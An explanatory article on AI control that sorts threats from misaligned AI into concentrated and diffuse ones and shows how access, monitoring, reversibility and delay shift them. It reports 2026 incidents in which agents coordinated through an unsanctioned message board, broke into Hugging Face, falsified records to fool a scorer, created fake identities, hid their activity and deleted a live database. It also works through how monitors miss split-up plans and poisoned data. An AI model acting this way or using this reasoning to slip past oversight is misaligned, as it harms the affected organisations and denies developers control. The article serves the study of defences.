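# How deployment details decide whether an AI threat is concentrated or diffuse

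## What do concentrated and diffuse threats mean?

An AI system that works against its developer could do great harm through a few blatant acts or through many small ones. AI safety researchers call the first kind of threat concentrated and the second diffuse. A model that copied its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the company's servers to an outside machine in an afternoon would be carrying out a concentrated threat. An example of a diffuse threat is a model employed as a research assistant that does slightly worse safety research than it could, every working day for a year, without anyone being able to name a day on which it did anything wrong.

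A concentrated threat needs few actions or little time, and each action is usually strong evidence of bad intent. A diffuse threat needs many actions, each of which is only weak evidence. "Intent" here means that the action serves a harmful outcome the system is pursuing and is not just an error. The term doesn't imply anything about what the system feels or understands. These definitions are the ends of a spectrum, and many threats fall between them, such as a coding agent that plants one small flaw in each of thirty software updates.

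*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from a threat model much like the year of poor research, in which an AI research assistant inside a frontier AI company sabotages safety, security and alignment research. In each scenario, the model under test helps with research tasks and has chances to perform below its best. If the sabotage worked, researchers would generally make smaller changes to the model they were studying, leave it unchanged, or bring it closer to the saboteur's values.

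### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction comes from AI control, a branch of safety research that tries to keep AI systems from causing catastrophe even if they work to defeat the safeguards around them. Ryan Greenblatt set it out in March 2025, in Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*; Redwood Research is a nonprofit that specialises in the problem. He sorted the threats into three clusters:

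- Violating internal security invariants. These are security properties that a company needs to hold at all times, such as the rule that a monitor watches every agent it uses internally. An agent that switches off its monitor breaks one, and so does an agent that gives itself extra permissions.
- Sabotaging work that bears on AI risk, such as alignment research, security code or the training of the next model. The saboteur may simply make sure that the work fails, or may engineer a particular result, such as a hidden backdoor in a successor model.
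- Causing problems through side effects. Here the work itself may be sound and the damage comes by another way, for instance when an agent persuades employees to disregard safety concerns.

Greenblatt observed that most violations of security invariants take only a few actions, while sabotage and side effects mostly require many bad ones. He counts an action as bad if the system would have acted differently had it not been misaligned, that is, had its aims not conflicted with its developer's, so both a theft and a half-hearted literature search can count. He called the two patterns concentrated and non-concentrated failures, and "diffuse" is a shorter word for the second. He also warned that the three categories overlap. The theft of a company's algorithmic secrets, for example, can look like any of them.

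Greenblatt's highest-priority threat is a rogue deployment inside the company. His colleague Buck Shlegeris had introduced that term in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* for a model deployment without the developer's safety measures. An internal rogue deployment runs in the company's own datacentre, and an external one runs elsewhere. Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to computers its developer doesn't control, can lead to an external deployment. People can also start rogue deployments. Shlegeris's examples include outside hackers and an employee who skips the safety steps out of laziness.

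METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different definition. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An employee who knowingly runs a model with its monitor off has therefore created a rogue deployment by Shlegeris's definition, but probably not by METR's. Shlegeris's definition is more useful for sorting threats because whether the safeguards are running is a fact about the system's surroundings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated in METR's assessment. METR judged that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in early 2026, but not the means to make them highly robust. Deciding whether such an escape is one act or a long campaign requires a separate worked case.

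Before Greenblatt's essay, "concentrated failure" was contrasted with "auditing failure". Both terms describe how review can fail when a company cannot have people read everything its agents do and instead has them carefully read a random sample. In an auditing failure, a reviewer sees a harmful action and mistakes it for ordinary work. In a concentrated failure, the system does irreversible harm in so few actions, or so fast, that no reviewer gets to them in time. Both can happen at once, since an action that nobody sampled may also be one that nobody would have recognised as harmful. The later contrast replaced "unrecognised actions" with "many actions". People now use "diffuse" for both, although the two do not always occur together.

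### The number of actions and what each one gives away

The more actions a harmful plan takes, the more likely reviewers are to see at least one of them. If reviewers read a random share *p* of all actions, and the plan takes *n* actions, the chance that they read at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they read one action in a hundred, they have about a 5% chance of reading part of a five-action plan and are almost certain to read part of a thousand-action plan.

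How the reviewer then interprets the action depends on its incrimination, meaning how strongly it shows bad intent rather than error. This can be measured as the probability that a system with bad intent would take the action, divided by the probability that an honest but fallible system would. The ratio is enormous for an unrequested upload of model weights to an unknown server, because an honest system would almost never do that. In a hypothetical research case, an honest assistant botches 10% of its experiments and a saboteur botches 12%. The saboteur is only 1.2 times as likely to botch any given experiment, so a single failure is too little evidence for an accusation. Reviewers would have to grade about 900 experiments before the gap between the two rates reached two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing a real difference from chance. They would also have to know that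 the honest rate is 10%, which they seldom would for a new model doing new research.

Crossing the two properties gives four cases.

| | Each action is strong evidence of bad intent | Each action is weak evidence of bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Few actions** | A model copies its weights to an outside server in an afternoon (concentrated) | A model leaves one innocent-looking bug in critical security code |
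| **Many actions** | Agents post thousands of messages about evading their restrictions on a website that hardly anyone reads | A model does slightly worse safety research for a year (diffuse) |

The definitions of "concentrated" and "diffuse" describe the top-left and bottom-right cells. Threats in the other two cells have one property of a concentrated threat and one of a diffuse threat, so neither term fully fits them.

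Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay allows for serious harm from a single bug as an exception, because some outputs are so critical that a few actions sabotaging them could cause serious problems. He expects little trouble from this because he thinks a developer can easily identify these rare cases and review them more closely. That seems right for the final training run of a new model, which everyone involved knows is important. It is less convincing for a login check that an engineer wrote years ago and that half the company's systems now depend on, because the developer has to know which code is critical before the bug goes in. Closer review also helps less here than it would against theft. A reviewer can find and fix the bug without knowing whether it was deliberate, so the same model stays in use.

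In his own Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris argues that catastrophes without a rogue deployment generally take many actions, at least for models not wildly more capable than people, which gives the developer many chances to notice. He acknowledges that he might be wrong, and the most compelling counterexample he had heard was that a model might spoil its successors' alignment in a few actions, for instance by poisoning their training data. Threats in the top-right cell may therefore exist, but nobody has established how common they are.

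A recent case fits the bottom-left cell. Fortune (2026) reported that Nightingale, a group of independent researchers, found that agents belonging to OpenAI had exchanged messages for about two months on DseWiki, a little-used wiki for German-speaking programmers that anyone can edit. According to the Reuters account relayed in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, and about half the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI. Some messages were about getting round OpenAI's restrictions and concealing the activity. A moderator began removing pages in June, but the researchers found the activity only in late August. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had learnt of it some weeks before they did anything to make it public, if they ever did.

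OpenAI did not disclose the episode. It disputes that the activity was a hacking attempt, and it told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. The case belongs in this cell whether or not it was a hacking attempt, because the agents wrote openly and at great volume. Incrimination also depends on who is looking, which the ratio above leaves implicit. Thousands of blatant acts are easy to catch only if someone who can interpret them reads them. The moderator of a hobby site sees junk pages to delete, while a security engineer at the company running the agents would see them discussing how to escape its rules.

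Where a threat falls on the spectrum affects when a developer has to act. Fast, irreversible harm has to be stopped before it happens, so Greenblatt recommends that developers sometimes block suspicious actions until someone has reviewed them, and that the review be quick because every blocked action holds up real work. Where nothing very bad can happen quickly, he thinks it acceptable to let the work go ahead and review it later, even after a substantial delay. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research essay points out that a threat involving few actions can still leave the developer time to respond. For example, a model might produce one batch of data that would make the next generation of models misaligned, and the developer would have until the training run to find it.

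### Goal, route and setup

Whether an AI threat is concentrated or diffuse depends mostly on details missing from the short names people often use for threats, such as "self-exfiltration" or "research sabotage". A goal is the harmful outcome the system aims for. A route is the specific series of actions it would take to reach that outcome. The setup is the deployment details around the system: its tools, network access and permissions, how its work is reviewed and logged, and the task people have given it.

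Anthropic's risk reports already distinguish between a goal and the route to it, though they do not use those words. METR (2026), reviewing the company's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, lists eight "risk pathways", which Anthropic defines as intermediate unwanted outcomes that create the conditions for a later catastrophe. Two of them share the goal of spoiling safety research but differ in how a model would pursue it. One is diffuse sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), and the other is targeted sabotage. Anthropic kept both in an April 2026 assessment, under the headings "Diffuse sandbagging" and "Targeted undermining". Self-exfiltration has a single entry in both documents, labeled neither diffuse nor targeted, although a model could also do this in more than one way.

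A goal also needs a stated end point. Shlegeris divides a catastrophe that involves a rogue deployment into two steps: something goes wrong while the safeguards are in place and lets the rogue deployment begin, and the rogue deployment then causes the catastrophe. He thinks starting the rogue deployment may be simple, whereas amassing power or building weapons afterwards takes a great deal of work. A handful of actions might be enough to get a copy of the model running outside the company, but the copy would need many more to gain lasting power. Two analysts can disagree about whether escape is concentrated merely because they have chosen different end points.

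Written threats omit the setup more often than any other part, and two of its elements need a definition. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which a system can affect the world. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance. For example, if a company keeps its payment card in an unlocked drawer, the card is an affordance for a new clerk in the accounts office, who can pick it up and spend money with it. The manager's instruction that the clerk may buy stationery for up to £50 is a permission. The clerk can physically spend far more than £50, but would break a rule by doing so. A permission can also exist without an affordance. If the manager authorises the clerk to approve invoices but forgets to create a login, the clerk can't approve any.

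A coding agent may hold a password that opens more of the network than its task requires, or it may have approval to run an experiment but no machine to run it on. Developers cannot remove every dangerous affordance, because agents that write software and train models need some of them to do the job. Shlegeris says that without control measures, AI systems that work on machine learning inside a company will probably need affordances they could use to start a rogue deployment. In his view, whether internal rogue deployment is a problem at all depends on the interface the AI works through, and he worries most about cases where the AI does research with direct access to the weights.

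His answer suggests more generally that where a threat falls on the spectrum depends on the route the AI takes in a particular setup, not on its goal alone. In the earlier example of copying weights, an agent that can read the weights and has an open internet connection may need only a few commands. An agent that has neither must first obtain both, perhaps through many small changes to systems that other people maintain, and each change might pass for routine engineering. The outcome is the same, but the number of actions differs, and so does what a reviewer could infer from any one of them.

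Greenblatt's clusters suggest an objection to the claim that deployment details decide whether a threat is concentrated or diffuse. If violations of security invariants are mostly concentrated and sabotage is mostly diffuse, then a developer can learn most of what it needs to know from the goal alone, and the setup only accounts for exceptions. The claim would be false if the main goals stayed in the same category across the setups that companies really use, and true but of little use if they changed category only in setups that no company would build. Testing it requires holding a goal fixed and changing the setup one detail at a time.

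The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* builds its scenarios from separate components, which the evaluators vary to measure how each affects the model's behaviour. One variant replaces the safety-related purpose of the research with an ordinary one, such as better performance in mathematics, but keeps the threat that the model will be replaced. Another removes the threat of replacement too. These comparisons measure whether a model chooses to sabotage its task. To classify threats, evaluators need to make the same kind of comparison but measure the number and character of the steps that the sabotage would take.

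Five features of a deployment most affect where a threat falls on the spectrum from concentrated to diffuse. The system's affordances and permissions together determine how many harmful steps a route to harm requires. Reversibility (whether anyone can undo the harm) and time to harm (the delay between a harmful action and the damage it causes) determine how long a developer has to respond. The fifth feature is what the system would lose if caught, which affects whether a single blatant act is worth the risk to it or a long series of deniable ones serves it better.

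## How do access and permissions change the number of harmful steps?

Suppose a hypothetical company runs forty online services and uses an AI agent to maintain their software. The agent's harmful goal is to gain hidden access to all forty. In one setup, the agent has permission to change all the live services, and they all load a shared component, so a single change to that component achieves the goal. In another setup, the company gives the agent access to only one service per task, so the agent has to make a separate change in each of forty tasks. The model and the goal are the same in both setups, but the number of harmful actions, *n*, is 1 in the first and 40 in the second.

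Suppose the company has a 10% chance of noticing each harmful action, meaning that someone sees it, recognises it as harmful and stops the agent. A single action then has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, but the chance that all forty go unnoticed is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. In the second setup, the company would on average catch the agent at around its tenth change, with about thirty services still unharmed.

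The chance of noticing a harmful change is probably not 10% in both setups, though. A change to a component that forty services share would probably get a closer look than a small edit to one of them, and a small edit is easier to pass off as maintenance. If the company notices each small change only 1% of the time, there is a 67% chance that all forty go unnoticed. If it notices only about one in 380, the agent is no more likely to be caught over forty changes than over one change at 10%, so the restriction doesn't improve detection. Narrower access of this kind makes the threat more diffuse.

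Multiplying 0.9 by itself forty times also assumes that the company's chance of noticing one change doesn't depend on whether it noticed the others. Suppose its monitor catches 20% of the harmful actions of the agents it covers, but covers only half of the agents. The average is still 10% per action. But an agent in the uncovered half can make any number of changes without anyone noticing, so the chance that the plan goes unnoticed is about 50% instead of 1.5%. If whatever hides the first change also hides all the others, the chance is 90% however many changes there are. Dependence can also help the company, because forty similar changes form a pattern, and a reviewer who recognises one can look for the rest.

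The agent could avoid the forty-step route by first obtaining wider access and then changing the shared component. This route is shorter, but its actions are more suspicious. If it takes four actions and the company has a 30% chance of noticing each, the agent's chance of going unnoticed is 0.7^4, or 24%. Restricting the agent to one service at a time has then cut its chance from 90% to 24%, rather than to the 1.5% for the forty-step route, because a system that pursued the goal competently would take the easier route.

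### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Working out *n* for a real deployment requires a description of the setup. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides that description into three parts: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Stix and colleagues say they chose these parts because researchers do not agree on which abilities and tendencies would let an AI system escape human control, or at what level. A company can decide what access to grant without settling that question.

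A system's deployment context is the environment it works in and the job it does there. Stix and colleagues compare two military systems, one that only scans and transliterates archive documents and one in active use for targeting. Both systems work in the same environment, but only the second is in what they call a high-stakes context, where a malfunction could do severe damage and is more likely to spread because of complexity and lack of time. They also class AI research and development as high-stakes, alongside the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They want decision-makers to establish whether a context is high-stakes and whether a failure in it could cascade through connected systems. Whether a failure can cascade directly affects *n*. In the invented company, one change was enough because forty services loaded the same component.

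For each affordance, the company should ask whether the task needs it, then consider every action it makes possible, including those that are easy to overlook. For example, an AI system that can open cloud accounts and manage their credentials can give itself more resources or raise its own privileges. If the task needs the affordance, the company can still use permissions to limit how the system uses it.

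The principle of least privilege is a long-established rule in computer security that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. The setup with one service per task applies this rule to an agent. Stix and colleagues discuss the principle under permissions, although their test for affordances follows the same reasoning. They also suggest that the company weigh the benefits of a broader permission against the loss of oversight. Permission to run any code on a machine is an extreme case, because a person grants it once and then, in practice, has no further involvement in what the agent does. They warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances or permissions.

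Least privilege makes legitimate work harder. If the agent had to repair the same fault in all forty services, it would need forty grants of access for a job that takes an afternoon. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that such limits make a system less useful, and they expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen the limits.

When affordances and permissions differ, as they did for the clerk with the payment card, the effect on *n* depends on whether software enforces the permission or whether it exists only as an instruction. If the company's servers reject every change outside the assigned service, the agent needs extra steps to get past them. If the agent is instructed to leave the other thirty-nine services alone but its password still opens all of them, *n* is still 1. The instruction makes that one action more incriminating, because an honest agent would have little reason to take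 it. An agent that has approval but no login needs an extra step to get the login, but that step looks routine because somebody has already approved the access.

### Three incidents in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 give some evidence of what agents do when they have or use access in ways their operators didn't intend. All three happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can break into computer systems. The testers ran the models without some of the safeguards used in public deployment.

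The largest incident began inside OpenAI and ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to have contact with the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, a total of three across the six runs. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute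 (AISI) describes 122 runs across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Incident | Access the operators meant to give | Access the agents started with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Software packages, with no internet access and no contact between agents | The same, but through a package service that many agents shared |
| Anthropic | No internet access | Open internet access, by mistake |
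| AISI | Open internet access | Open internet access |

OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the internal service that supplied software packages, and in May some agents began using it to leave notes for one another. They did not have to break into anything to start. METR found that when the practice resumed in July, the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough. Those permissions were about as narrow as the task allowed, but the setup fell short on the broader test for affordances, because a service that many agents can reach also gives them a way to communicate.

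The models in Anthropic's evaluations had internet access that the people running the tests didn't know about. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left it open. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the hidden data they had to retrieve. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools, but did not specifically instruct them to keep away from real people. In both cases, the written permissions left it unclear what the agents could do with the access they had.

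Anthropic points out that its models reached the internet by an open path, whereas OpenAI's exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI's agents also took two weeks in May to get from their first note to their first unintended internet access. This is what one would expect if restricting access adds steps, but it is weak evidence because the models, the tasks and the amount of effort the agents put in also differed.

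Events inside a single run are more informative because the model and its goal stay the same when an obstacle appears. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package. It needed an account, and to open one it needed contact details it did not have. It tried several ways of getting them before one worked. If it had already had an account, it could have skipped those steps. The package was then public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A single action can therefore have wide effects when other people's systems pick up its results automatically.

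In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It could not add the code without a human maintainer's approval, so it researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press for approval. After someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused to approve the code. Because the agent needed approval, it took a long series of actions where one might have been enough. The extra steps were also more incriminating than a bad piece of code, since an honest agent would almost never invent people to vouch for its work.

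A restriction therefore makes a threat more diffuse if the agent can still reach its goal by repeating actions it is permitted to take, as in the forty small changes. If the agent has to get round the restriction, it may take a longer route with more blatant steps. This happened at AISI, where the agent's attempt to get round another restriction produced the unusual network traffic that first alerted the security team.

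The incidents also show how the independence assumption can fail. OpenAI's monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, covered a large majority of its internal coding-agent use but were not running on the evaluations in question. Every agent's actions fell into the same gap, much as in the company whose monitor covered only half of its agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some agents also tampered with records that reviewers would later read. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The falsifications were all small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Even so, falsifying a record makes later actions harder to notice.

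Someone must also stop a harmful action once it is seen. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. That alert would count as a miss under the worked example's definition of noticing. AISI's alert on 28 July counts as a success for the whole group of runs because the team ended them all within about an hour, then found the other unsanctioned actions by reviewing the full set.

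Some of the findings concern how willing a model is to take harmful steps, not how many steps it needs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This test comes closer to a matched comparison of setups, but it also measures only willingness.

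As far as the investigators could tell, none of the agents was planning a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass their evaluation. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Anthropic saw no model pursue a goal of its own. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at the assigned task and cannot yet say when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world. METR's remit did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incidents help identify the routes that a given degree of access leaves open, but their step counts are poor estimates for a system with a catastrophic aim, which might make fewer detours and would have more reason to avoid attention.

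### Counting actions across many agents

The number of harmful actions in an incident depends heavily on what counts as one action. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That would be about 24 events per agent if they were spread evenly over 700 agents, but together they also form a single intrusion. Anthropic counts its six runs as three incidents because four of them affected the same organisation. In one of the other two runs, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, which could count as 9,000 actions or as one. AISI notes that its 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

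When estimating the chance of detection, we should count an action separately if it gives a person or a safeguard a separate chance to step in. Suppose an agent with access to all forty services runs one script that changes each of them. If nobody can interrupt the script, *n* is 1, even though the log records forty changes. If each change has to wait for someone's approval, *n* is 40. By this standard, *n* is probably far lower than the 17,000 events, because the agents acted at machine speed over a weekend and no one could have judged each event before the next.

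The number of harmful steps also depends on whose actions the company counts together. Suppose the invented company assigns forty agents, one to each service, and each agent makes one harmful change. Each agent has an *n* of 1 and a 90% chance of going unnoticed, while the group has an *n* of 40 and a 1.5% chance. The goal is a hidden way into all forty services, so only the group's figure gives the chance of reaching it unnoticed. Least privilege still forces the agents to make forty changes in total, but no agent has to make more than one, and they can all act at the same time.

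Pooling can also reduce the total number of steps. One of OpenAI's agents found exposed login details for Hugging Face and posted them on the message board, which saved the others the search. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the group. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. One agent also directed some of the work, handing out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agent runs that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. An analyst who counted only one agent's actions would have missed most of the work that made them possible.

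Something similar happened on a smaller scale at AISI. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts and other material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. This gave the later agents resources that AISI had never given them, so a route that took the first agent many steps could take the next one fewer. The reuse also means that AISI's 122 runs were not fully independent trials.

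However, adding together the actions of every agent that a company runs would be a mistake. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most of them never used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Others found the board, described the hacking in their reasoning as unethical and declined to take part. A more sensible rule is to count agents together if they work towards the same goal or pass one another access or information that saves steps. Copies of one model could belong in the same count without communicating, if each would make the same harmful change in the same circumstances.

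Coordination also creates evidence. Agents that divide a plan among themselves may each do little that looks suspicious, but if they have to discuss it, the plan as a whole becomes easier to recognise. Each of the 70,000 messages and files gave someone at OpenAI another chance to discover the group, and an open discussion of how to cheat is much stronger evidence than one odd edit. An internal team did see an agent using the message board in late May, but the OpenAI leaders who handled the security response in early July did not grasp its significance.

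Reviewers can only recognise the whole if they look at the agents' records together. Suppose that no single change in the invented company is conclusive, but reviewers have a 10% chance of flagging each one as odd, and the company investigates after three flags. If it keeps a separate tally for each agent, forty agents that make one change each will never trigger an investigation. If it keeps one tally for all forty, the chance of reaching three flags is about 78%, assuming independence. A shared tally would also collect more false alarms from honest work, so the company would need to estimate how often honest agents produce odd-looking changes before choosing the threshold.

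## What difference do reversibility and delay make?

Suppose the company with forty services notices three odd changes and opens an investigation. If the agent's changes have done no damage yet, engineers can reverse all of them, including those the agent made before anyone was suspicious. If the agent made the same number of harmful changes but used each hidden entrance to copy customer records within minutes of creating it, the investigation comes too late for every service it has already changed.

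The time in which a company can still find and undo an action before its damage is done is the recovery window. A company can recover from a harmful action if

time to find + time to undo < time to harm.

The time to find is the time from an action until someone who can respond recognises it as harmful. It is infinite if nobody ever does. The time to undo is how long the company then takes to remove the action's effects. It is infinite if nobody can reverse the action, as when model weights reach a computer the company doesn't control. The time to harm is the time from the action until the damage.

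### The same poisoned data in two setups

Training-data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer doesn't want. An AI system could do this if a company used it to write training data for its successor. Suppose it writes a poisoned batch 60 days before training begins. If a reviewer finds the fault on day 30 and the company needs 5 days to replace the batch, the replacement is ready on day 35 and the new model never trains on the bad data. The reviewer could find the fault as late as day 54 and the company would still have time to replace the batch before training begins.

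Now suppose the company trains a model every night on the data that arrived that day. The same reviewer finds the same fault on day 30, but the model trained on that batch a month earlier. If the company saved earlier versions of the model, it can restore one and lose a month of training, but it can't take back the advice the model gave or the data it wrote for other models during that month.

The system produced one batch in each setup, and both batches look equally suspicious. But a monthly review is enough in the first setup, while in the second someone has to check the data before each night's training. The first setup matches the data-batch example in a reader's comment on Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay. The reader's other example was dangerously insecure code that rarely runs. Both examples suggest that "few actions" is too broad a reason for blocking, because a company that followed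 it strictly would delay a lot of work that it could safely review later.

The company can also lengthen the time to harm by holding each day's data for 40 days before training. The same reviewer would then be in time, but the model would always learn from data at least 40 days old. The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US favour such trade-offs. According to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility over efficiency until security practices for agents mature.

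A long window can also increase the number of actions a plan needs, which makes the threat more diffuse. If reviewers find and replace three-quarters of the poisoned batches before training, a system that needs ten of them to remain would have to write about forty.

The number of poisoned examples a plan needs also depends on what the successor is supposed to do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses this pathway for its model Claude Mythos Preview. To make a successor pursue unwanted aims consistently, the model would have to supply enough data to change the successor's goals, while keeping each example too subtle to give the plan away and the total amount of suspicious data too small to prompt an investigation. Anthropic estimates that this would take more data than one transcript can hold, so a single lapse would not be enough unless the model also carried out some other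 attack.

Making a successor misbehave only in particular circumstances takes much less data. *AI Integrity* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The documents came to about 287,500 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A system with the right access might add that much in a few actions, though Anthropic thinks a monitor might catch it writing the code to produce the data. "Training-data poisoning" can therefore refer to a threat near either end of the spectrum from concentrated to diffuse, even before anyone specifies the training schedule.

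### Code backdoors and later exploiters

A backdoor in code is a hidden weakness that lets someone into a system later. It does no damage until someone uses it, so the delay before harm depends on when someone able to use it arrives. Suppose engineers find a planted weakness after 20 days and remove it in one. They have plenty of time if the only system able to use it is a successor model due in six months. But if another copy of the same model already works on the same network and can use the weakness the afternoon it is planted, the fix comes about three weeks too late. Removing the weakness then prevents further entry through it, but the engineers still have to trace whatever the intruder changed in the meantime.

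Anthropic's assessment covers planted weaknesses that later models would find easily and people would not. Anthropic expects that a model would need significant strategic thinking, many attempts or both to add much to the company's existing vulnerabilities this way. The model would also need considerable skill to avoid raising alarms. Anthropic reviews security-relevant code more consistently than early research code, and it thinks catching a fairly low percentage of attempts would probably prevent significant harm.

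That judgement depends on the recovery window. Suppose the coding agent plants one flaw in each of thirty software updates, and reviewers have an independent 5% chance of noticing each flaw. They then have a 79% chance of noticing at least one. If all thirty flaws are dormant, finding one can lead the company to search for the others and remove them before anyone exploits them. If someone exploits each flaw on the day it is planted, finding one protects only the updates that the agent has not yet reached.

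Most of Anthropic's monitoring is asynchronous, meaning it examines agents' work afterwards. Anthropic considers this a significant defence against recoverable threats but unsuitable for unrecoverable actions. For those, it relies on measures that block the action, though their effectiveness varies by pathway. Faster monitoring can cut detection time to minutes, but that is still too slow to prevent damage that takes seconds.

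### How often are agents' actions irreversible?

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by what it would take to reverse their effects. They range from actions that leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file, to those that have no remedy or whose remedy costs too much. How much of a task is reversible depends on the agent's tools, so a company can work it out before the agent starts. For example, writing to customers is reversible if the agent can only save draft emails, but not if it can send them. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which suits cases where a company can restore some of what it lost.

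Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest set of figures. It examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public API. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

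Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one. But they probably cluster, with an agent that answers customers' emails making many and an agent that edits code making few or none.

Claude classified the calls behind these figures, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, though they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. They found that Claude often overestimated human involvement. They also could not separate real work from tests. For classifying threats, the biggest limitation is that they examined each call in isolation. Writing a batch of training data, for example, looks like an ordinary file edit. Someone can undo it that afternoon, but not after a model trains on the data that night.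 The 0.8% figure therefore leaves out actions that become irreversible because nobody reversed them in time.

A reversible action may still take a long time to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, describes rollback, the ability to undo the effects of a bad record, as the rarest capability among these agents. To undo those effects, engineers need to know which decisions relied on the record, and they can't find out if the system never logged the connection. They might delete a false memory in seconds and then spend weeks looking for what the agent did because of it.

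### The PocketOS deletion and the value of backups

In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it found that login details didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let the agent delete live data.

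The volume also held the backups, so the deletion removed them too. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, and nothing in Crane's account suggests a harmful aim. A deliberate attack would have had the same timing, and no later review could have stopped it.

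Railway could have given the company more time. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's web dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, while its API carried it out at once. Earlier that month, antjanlaban (2026) described in *Postgress volume lost* having deleted the wrong volume through the API. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, but that a deletion through the dashboard would have triggered an email with a link to restore the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. With that delay, Crane's ten minutes would have left PocketOS almost two days to cancel the deletion.

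Railway eventually recovered all of PocketOS's data because it keeps separate disaster backups off-site, even for customers who have not set up their own. Whether the deletion counts as irreversible therefore depends on which damage is meant. PocketOS got its database back, but nobody could undo more than a day of disruption to its business.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an incident in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live system with a test system and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly erased months of work on a finished season. If the original footage survived, the loss would not be permanent, but editors would need months to redo work that was due in weeks, so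 the harm would occur before they could undo the loss.

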